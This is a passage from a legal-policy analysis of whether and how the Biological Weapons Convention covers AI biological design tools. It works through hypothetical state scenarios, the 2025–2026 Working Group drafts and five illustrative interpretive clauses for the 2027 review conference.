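Article IV gives a state its best legal basis for regulating AI tools, because the "necessary measures" it requires may restrict things that are not weapons. Governments already decide who may work with dangerous pathogens in hospitals and universities, for example, even though that work is lawful. A state therefore has to show only that restricting a model is necessary for prevention, not that the model is an agent or equipment.

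Alexanian and colleagues similarly argue that, because states must take any necessary measures and people could use synthetic DNA to make weapons, states should control it, ideally by having suppliers check both the order and the customer. Britain told a BWC meeting in 2011 that such screening was relevant to Article IV. That year it also proposed that the review conference recognise the value of overseeing "relevant people, materials, knowledge and information" throughout the scientific life cycle. A model contains knowledge in a usable form, so Britain's proposal would fit AI tools rather well. However, like the other proposals in the compilation, it shows what one government was prepared to accept rather than what all of them agreed.

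A government that opposed restrictions could use the DNA argument too. A design is harmless until somebody makes it, and a company that screens DNA orders can stop dangerous designs from any tool, including foreign ones. The government could say that if screening works, restricting the tools is unnecessary and would mostly burden medical researchers. Supporters of restrictions would reply that a check against known pathogens may miss a design that resembles none of them. Which side is right depends on how well screening works and how capable the tools are, so the answer may change without any change in the treaty.

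State practice suggests that Article IV leaves governments considerable freedom. Alexanian and colleagues found that few countries expressly include synthetic nucleic acids in their domestic controls, and they give the United States, Denmark, Hungary, Britain, France and South Africa as examples of those that do. If the article required a control at every stage between an idea and a weapon, most parties would already be in breach over synthetic nucleic acids, whether or not they controlled design software.

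Security Council resolution 1540 may reach further than the Convention here. It obliges all states to establish "appropriate controls over related materials", which a footnote defines to include technology that could be used to design biological weapons. The definition is limited to technology already covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists. It would include the software on Australia's list, but probably not a new general model that is on no list.

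### Article X and access to technology

Article X gives parties a right to take part, as fully as possible, in exchanges of "equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. An AI model fits the word "information" far better than anything in Article I. This makes it harder to read Article I broadly, because the drafters mentioned information when they wrote about exchange but not when they listed what states may not possess.

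The right is limited because governments promise only to facilitate exchange, and nothing in the article entitles a foreign laboratory to a copy of a particular company's model. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), each party interprets for itself the article's scope and the standard for complying with it. In the 2006 declaration, the parties also acknowledged that new biotechnology could increase the potential for misuse.

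The right still limits what governments can do under Articles III and IV. Alexanian and colleagues conclude that controls should make "a reasonable distinction between prohibited and peaceful uses". That distinction is easier to make for DNA than for a design tool, because a DNA supplier can see what each customer has ordered. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also check its users and their requests, but it can check neither once people have downloaded the model. A rule that barred all foreigners from a tool would be much harder to defend under Article X than one that screened every user.

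Governments may have legitimate reasons to share these tools with one another, including to enforce the ban itself. SIPRI (2026) examines the use of AI to monitor laboratory activity and to classify goods for export control. But NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on transfers were among the most contested subjects at the Working Group's August session. Some states prioritized access to technology and expertise, while others defended their sovereign authority to restrict transfers that could contribute to weapons. Neither group would easily accept that Article X already settles the question for AI tools.

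### A state designs a weapon but makes nothing

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI tool to design a virus for use against an enemy's population, then stores the finished design and orders no DNA.

The ministry's lawyers would argue that the state has only a file, not an agent, and that Article I does not ban research. They might add that the design could fail in the laboratory, as many do. The opposing argument is that the ministry has done what "develop" describes. Failure is a normal part of development, and a state whose rocket exploded on the launch pad would still have been developing a rocket.

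The second argument is better because the ministry chose a specific agent and a hostile purpose, and it completed a large part of the work. The understanding on other fields of science also rules out the defence that the work was computing rather than biology.

Proving a violation would be much harder than settling the legal question. The ministry would say that it was studying a threat for a protective purpose, to prepare a vaccine. The size of a physical stockpile can show that such a claim is false, because testing a vaccine does not require tonnes of anthrax. A single design offers no similar evidence, so the accusers would need documents or witnesses to prove the ministry's purpose.

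### A state trains a model only for weapons

Now suppose the ministry has no design yet, but has gathered data and trained a model whose only purpose is to design biological weapons.

Training an AI design tool is closer to building a weapons factory than to building a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to destroy chemical weapons production facilities, but the BWC has no such rule. Someone reading the BWC narrowly would conclude that the drafters left out tools of production, and that training the model is only preparation. The model is also not an agent, and it falls outside the clause on equipment because it does not use agents.

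A broad reader would look at the programme as a whole. They would argue that a state has started to develop weapons once it has paid people to create the means of designing them, with no other use in view, even if the first product is a model instead of a sequence. Mr Duncan's account of the 2016 understanding would support this reading, because the model is assumed to have no peaceful purpose.

The state has probably violated Article I, although the case is weaker than the one about the finished design. The violation is the programme, not the model. Article II would not require the state to destroy the model, because that article covers only agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. The state would still have to stop the programme under the general rule that a state must end a continuing breach. A government that stopped the work but kept the model, saying the model was now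 used for vaccines, would be difficult to challenge.

### A state laboratory owns a dual-use model

A public health institute has a model that can design vaccines and could also help design a pathogen. Other governments know about it and are uneasy.

The institute does not violate Article I by owning the model, which is not an Article I item and in any case has a peaceful purpose. Even the strict test of justification that *A Dangerous Loophole* proposes would apply to biological material, so a critic would first have to show that the model counts as an agent.

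The parties' understandings on security do not cover AI design tools. In 2006 they called for measures to protect agents and toxins in laboratories from unauthorised access and removal, but did not mention data or software. A thief who copies an AI model may arguably do more harm than one who steals a vial. This gives governments a good reason to protect the model under Article IV, but it does not show that the 2006 text already requires them to.

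A neighbouring state worried about a government's AI design model can use Article V to ask what the model is for. The parties agreed in 2006 that states should give a specific and timely response to concerns about compliance. An evasive answer would damage the government more than owning the model would.

### A company publishes the model

If a private company releases a similar model for anyone to download, as in the example at the start, the release does not normally count as an act of the company's government. The Convention binds states, so the government can be in breach only through its own acts or failures to act.

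Critics of a government that allows open release of AI design tools would first cite the 2006 understanding that states should authorise relevant transfers only for permitted uses. They would argue that the government has given up the control it promised, because nobody can check the intentions of everyone who downloads a file. The government would reply that the parties only called for such measures, and that in the same section they stated that Article III should not restrict peaceful transfers of "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials".

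Article IV obliges a state to prevent weapons development only on its territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction or control. If a terrorist group in another country uses the model to develop a pathogen, that development takes place outside the publishing state's jurisdiction. Article III does not clearly cover it either, because the rule on assistance does not mention private groups and the rule on transfers covers only Article I items. The Convention therefore has a gap for misuse by private groups abroad, the case in which open publication is most dangerous.

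The gap is narrower in practice because people in the company's own country can download the model too, and Article IV plainly applies to them. Any precaution that protected the public at home, such as testing models before release, would also protect people abroad. Even so, publishing the model does not by itself breach the present text. The government's legal position depends on what it knew about the risk and how it responded.

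### A state knows of the risk and does nothing

Suppose, finally, that government scientists warn that the company's next model could help an ordinary laboratory develop a dangerous pathogen. The government reads the warning and takes no action, and the company publishes the model.

The best argument for a breach is that Article IV requires measures to prevent as well as to prohibit. The International Court of Justice considered a similar duty, the duty to prevent genocide, in a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia. It held that the duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use the means reasonably available to it, even if they may not succeed. The Court also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide occurs. Article IV is stricter in this respect, because it requires each party to take the necessary measures whether or not anybody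 has developed a weapon.

The government can argue in its defence that the Convention leaves the choice of measures to each party. No understanding mentions AI models, and other governments may have allowed similar releases. The government can also cite Article X and the model's medical value.

This defence would be convincing from a government that had considered the warning, tightened its screening of DNA orders and concluded that it did not need to restrict the model. It is much less convincing from one that had not considered the matter at all. A state's freedom to choose between measures does not allow it to take none, and in 2006 the parties called on states without the necessary measures to adopt them "without delay".

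A government is therefore most likely to be in breach if it has a specific warning and no effective laws against biological weapons. A government with good criminal laws, controls on pathogens and DNA screening could probably ignore the AI model without violating Article IV as it stands, though that would be unwise. Neither the text nor the existing understandings settle whether a government with ordinary criminal laws, no screening and a credible warning would be in breach.

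## What a new understanding on AI could bind states to do

The parties could settle some of these questions by adopting a new understanding on AI at the 2027 review conference. How far it bound them would depend on which words of the Convention it interpreted, and how clearly. Their negotiators seem to have spent little time on AI so far.

### The Working Group's drafts

The 2022 review conference asked the Working Group for "specific and effective measures", not for interpretations of the articles. A statement of what the Convention means for AI would fit more naturally in the final declaration, which delegations negotiate at the review conference itself. In 2022 the parties agreed on future work but not on a declaration, and that could happen again.

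The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, circulated draft recommendations in October 2025. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) does not mention AI and refers only to "emerging and converging technologies". An earlier version named particular technologies in some paragraphs. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), some delegates objected that such references would become outdated and asked for "technology-agnostic" wording.

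Most of the draft's content on new technology is voluntary. For example, it encourages states to stay vigilant, share their views on risks and benefits, and use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of technologies that someone might misuse.

Under paragraph 13 of the first annex, states should take account of national circumstances and relevant international instruments while developing "necessary measures at the national level to prohibit and prevent" the intentional misuse of biology arising from these technologies. "Necessary measures", "prohibit" and "prevent" all come from Article IV. If a review conference adopted the paragraph, one could argue that the parties had accepted that Article IV extends to the misuse of tools such as AI. But "should" applies only to taking account of circumstances and instruments. The paragraph presupposes that states will be developing the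 measures and does not specify any.

CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report, so the chair called an extra session for February 2026. During that week, delegations raised the share of the text they had provisionally accepted from about 60 to 75 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The share had reached 93.5 per cent by the end of August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

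These figures overstate how much the parties have legally agreed. Delegations accept each paragraph *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If they do not, no delegation is bound by the individual paragraphs. In August, some delegations refused in plenary to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. A provisionally accepted paragraph therefore cannot be a subsequent agreement.

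The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. The UN Secretary-General urged delegations to reach consensus on the report that week, so that the 2027 conference could act on it "without delay" (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). The parties' annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, will set the conference's dates.

Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. CBW Events also heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might work better, and it suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the obvious candidate. The Protocol would be poorly suited to AI design tools because it bans the use of biological weapons but not their development, and design happens long before use.

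### What governments have asked for

Most delegations broadly support the draft. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that objected in recent sessions, though the United States has also resisted several passages. The main disputes are over export controls and sanctions, verification, and whether only the review conferences can take decisions or the annual meetings can too.

An earlier dispute shows that a majority's interpretation can achieve little. In 2024 many states wanted a special conference in 2025 to set up the two planned mechanisms, one on science and one on cooperation. Russia interpreted the Working Group's mandate differently, and the plan stalled. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, Japan and most of the EU, then submitted a paper with their own interpretation, but they still needed consensus to get a result from a special conference.

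Positions on verification could affect AI indirectly. In February 2026 the United States proposed that future talks on verification focus on Articles I and II, which would have left out how states regulate companies under Article IV. Many delegations resisted. India wanted any verification arrangements to apply equally to all parties.

CBW Events records only the chair mentioning AI at the August session. The chair warned of a gap between what the technology can do and governments' ability to prevent its misuse. The CBW Events reports on the February and August sessions record no delegation asking for a statement that the Convention covers AI tools. The reports are selective, so a national working paper may contain such a request, but it has not been a prominent demand.

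Governments have shown more interest in using AI to detect violations. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Under the October 2025 draft, a new working group on compliance would study whether scientific developments make new verification measures possible. It would report by the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032.

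A government that supports using AI for verification does not thereby take a position on whether Article I or Article IV covers design tools. It might oppose restrictions on those tools, because inspectors who rely on AI need access to good models. A lawyer should therefore not count support for AI verification as practice in favour of an interpretive statement.

### Five possible clauses

The following clauses are invented for illustration. "Model weights" in clause C are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

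- **A.** The Conference reaffirms that Article I applies when a state uses artificial intelligence to develop prohibited agents or toxins.
- **B.** The Conference agrees that "develop" in Article I includes the computational design of agents or toxins for hostile purposes.
- **C.** The Conference agrees that software and model weights made for that end are "equipment" under Article I.
- **D.** The Conference agrees that "necessary measures" under Article IV include testing dual-use AI design tools and restricting those that pose a serious risk.
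- **E.** The Conference encourages states to consider safeguards for AI design tools.

| Clause | Does it take a position on interpretation? | Can the text bear it? | What would a state have to do? | How could a reluctant state escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, on a point hardly in dispute | Easily | Nothing new | Deny a hostile purpose |
| B | Yes, on an open point | Yes | Refrain from such design and outlaw it at home | Call the work defensive research |
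| C | Yes | Mostly not | Destroy or convert the software, and never transfer it | Argue that the clause is an amendment |
| D | Yes, on an open point | Probably, if it allows for national circumstances | Arrange tests and create a power to restrict tools | Call the measures unnecessary, or adopt very light ones |
| E | Barely | Easily | At most, consider the matter | Consider it and do nothing |

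Clause A would mainly save time in arguments, because Article I already applies whatever science a state uses. Since A would place no new burden on any government, it might well attract consensus, and a delegation that wanted no further measures could claim that the conference had dealt with AI.

Clause B would have wider effects than its wording suggests, because the word "development" also appears in Article IV. If designing a pathogen on a computer counts as development, each party must prohibit and prevent it on its own territory. A country whose criminal law covered only people who make or possess an agent would have to extend that law to people who use a model to design one for an attack.

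Under B, a defence ministry that had designed a virus and stored the file would also lose its best legal argument, that it had only done research. It could still claim a protective purpose, because B includes the words "for hostile purposes". B needs those words because without them the clause would remove the exception for peaceful work, and opponents could fairly call it an amendment.

That objection is much stronger against clause C. Article I covers equipment designed to *use* agents, and a design tool helps to create them. A court might stretch the word if all the parties had agreed to that reading. But the sponsors would be taking a large risk for a small gain, since a state that trains a model only to design weapons is probably already developing them. A narrower clause on software that controls a sprayer or another means of delivery would fit the text. The sponsors should also put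 B and C in separate paragraphs, so that a government could reject C and still accept B.

Only clause D would clearly change the position of the government in the opening example, which has no law on AI design tools and where a software company offers one for download. Clauses A and B concern work for hostile purposes, and the company built its tool for something else, which also puts it outside clause C. Under D, the government would have failed to take a measure that all the parties had agreed was necessary. That failure would breach Article IV itself, so the government could not defend it by arguing that the declaration was only politically binding.

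The words "any necessary measures" are broad enough to cover D, but what is necessary varies between countries. A state with no AI developers has nothing to test, and a state that screens all DNA orders may need fewer restrictions than one that screens none. A workable version would apply to tools released by developers under a state's jurisdiction, and would let the state show that other measures achieve the same protection. Each qualification makes the clause fairer but also easier to evade. "Restricting" is also vague enough that a government could claim to comply by asking users to tick a box.

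Article IV requires each state party to take measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes", and a government might argue that this exempts it from restricting the publication of software if its constitution protects such publication. This would be a weak defence, because the phrase more naturally describes how a state adopts its measures than whether it has to adopt any.

D would also revive the argument about access to technology, because many importing countries would see a duty to restrict AI tools as another export control. In August 2026 a facilitator of the talks on sanctions and transfers described "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone" for a compromise. D is therefore probably the hardest of the five to get adopted.

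Clause E, which resembles most of the October 2025 draft, would still have one modest legal use. If the parties encourage safeguards, they presumably regard the safeguards as compatible with the Convention, so a government that screened a model's users would have a better answer to a complaint under Article X.

### Wording and conduct that would strengthen a clause

The most useful drafting choice is to tie the statement to a particular word or article. The phrase "agrees that 'develop' includes" leaves less room for argument than "agrees on the importance of addressing". The parties could also follow the model of the understanding on open-air release and declare that computational design of agents for hostile purposes is inconsistent with the undertakings in Article I.

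Delegations pay attention to verbs. The Tianjin guidelines, named after the Chinese city, are voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct, and they were a small subject of the August 2026 talks. China recalled that an earlier text had the parties "endorse" the guidelines, and said it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". Iran preferred "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence. Governments that bargain this hard over voluntary guidelines would not be very convincing if they later claimed to have accepted "agrees that" without noticing it.

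In 2011 the parties encouraged one another to report on Article X "at least biannually", and they repeated this in 2016. In August 2026 delegates realised that the English word can mean either twice a year or every two years. They compared the texts in the other five official languages, which all said every two years, and states' reporting practice was consistent with that. The problem was easy to solve because nobody had an interest in the other reading. A dispute over "model" or "design" would be more contentious, so the sponsors of a clause on AI should check the translations before adoption.

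A clause also needs every party's agreement in substance. If even one government declares at the time that it does not accept the interpretation, the clause is no longer clearly a subsequent agreement, though it would still be good evidence of what the others think. A government that says "we understand that this does not affect defensive research" may only be clarifying clause B, but one that says "we do not consider this an interpretation of the Convention" is contradicting it.

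Since silence is ambiguous, the sponsors could ask delegations to say in the plenary that they regard the sentence as an interpretation. A few such statements on the public record would help a later interpreter a good deal, but the request could also prompt a doubtful government to say the opposite.

The place of adoption matters for similar reasons. An annual meeting of the parties could in principle adopt a subsequent agreement. But some states insist that only a review conference may take decisions, and they could dispute a clause on that ground even if they might otherwise have accepted its content. One argument against their view is that the 2016 review conference left the next work programme to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted it. Adopting the understanding at a review conference would avoid this dispute.

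After adoption, national laws would add the most weight to the understanding, especially if governments gave the Convention as their reason. Suppose twenty countries required developers to test biological design tools and told the other parties that they had done so to carry out Article IV. Their laws would be evidence of how they read that article, whereas laws passed in response to public worry about AI in general would show little about it.

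States can conveniently say so in the annual exchange of information, which covers national legislation. Participation has improved. CBW Events counted 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, when about three fifths of the parties reported.

Repeating the understanding at the conference expected in 2032 would also help, mainly by giving absent and newly joined states a chance to object. Repetition could not fully make up for contrary conduct, however. If the governments that sponsored clause D then let their own companies release powerful tools untested, other states could reasonably conclude that nobody had meant the clause to state what Article IV requires.

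### Findings of a scientific advisory body

Many delegations hope that the planned Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism will keep the Convention up to date. Under the October 2025 draft, each party could nominate one expert to a review group, and a committee of up to 25 would draw on the group's work to advise the parties. Temporary groups of up to 15 could study narrow subjects. In August 2026 delegations provisionally agreed that the review group would report every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation of five years' work.

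AI would be an obvious subject for such a group. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention already have a comparable study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a temporary working group of the scientific advisory board at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements that treaty.

If the BWC experts found that a certain type of model gives serious help to people making weapons, and concluded that Article IV therefore requires states to restrict it, their reading of Article IV would not bind anyone. Under the draft, the mechanism has no "decision-making authority or rights on matters of policy". Under Conclusion 5 of the ILC Conclusions, only the conduct of the parties counts as subsequent practice, and these experts would serve as individuals even though governments would nominate them. In February 2026 many delegations opposed letting a government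 replace its own expert on the committee, partly because the experts would then look like government representatives.

Conclusion 13 covers bodies of independent experts, such as the committees that monitor human rights treaties. Their pronouncements may give rise to, or refer to, an agreement or practice of the parties. But a party's silence alone may not be presumed to mean that it accepts an expert body's interpretation. The conclusion defines these bodies as established under a treaty, so it is debatable whether a body created by a review conference decision would qualify, but the result would be the same under Conclusion 5.

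The scientific part of the finding could matter much more, because a state's duty to prevent harm may depend on what it knew or should have known, as in the Bosnian genocide case. Under the October 2025 draft, the secretariat may publish the mechanism's findings and send them to each state's national contact point. A government clearly warned in this way could hardly plead ignorance if it had to defend its inaction under Article IV.

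A government might still be able to cite a dissent, because the experts would work by consensus and record minority views. The science also would not show which precaution was necessary. To settle that, the parties would have to adopt the experts' conclusion as their own, in a sentence such as clause D, rather than merely welcome the report.

### Whether a clause on AI is worth pursuing

The objection that consensus produces weak text is more serious for clause D than for clause B. Meyer himself has described consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with, and on AI that description seems to fit clause E. The parties have nevertheless adopted firm statements by consensus before, including those on plant diseases and on the use of biological weapons. Both required little of a government that had no intention of making such weapons. Clause B would also require little of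 such a government beyond updating its criminal law, while D would burden governments and companies that have no hostile intentions.

Voting would not solve the problem, because recorded opposition would show that the parties did not all agree. States that could not reach consensus would do better to issue a joint statement of how they read the Convention. The statement would be only a supplementary means of interpretation at first, and other governments could join it later.

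Another objection is that naming AI may suggest the Convention does not cover technologies the parties leave out. Delegations had a similar worry in 2006, when they replaced a list of sciences with a general phrase. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen the Convention must cover the full range of threats, including those to agriculture and to materiel (military equipment and supplies) and those AI makes possible.

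Careful drafting can largely meet this concern. The parties could repeat the general sentence on scientific developments and introduce AI with "including". Clause B could avoid mentioning AI by providing that "develop" includes designing an agent for hostile purposes "by any means, including computation", which would also cover whatever replaces today's models. The delegates who asked for technology-agnostic text would have little reason to oppose this wording.

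The more basic criticism is that governments will not agree to limits on AI. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality. He thinks an agreement needs a shared perception of the threat, a common view that governments must address it, and few participants. In his view, none of these conditions holds now. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and China might enter talks mainly to slow American progress. He considers the United Nations the wrong place to begin because its membership is too diffuse.

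Lewis also doubts that AI changes the danger as much as people fear. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. AI can make a weapon more sophisticated without removing those problems. Controls are also hard to design. Earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries, since brewing equipment can also produce biological agents.

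Lewis's account of the politics is plausible, and the slow progress in Geneva supports it, but it concerns new limits on AI, and clauses A and B would not create any. China, Russia and the United States have already accepted a ban on developing biological weapons, and those clauses would only confirm that the ban applies to work done on a computer. Article I also prohibits developing a weapon however difficult it would be to use effectively. Lewis himself accepts that managing the risk means asking what is needed to supplement existing agreements such as the BWC. His doubts apply fully to clause D, which would require governments to test, and sometimes hold back, the products of an industry in which they are competing with one another.
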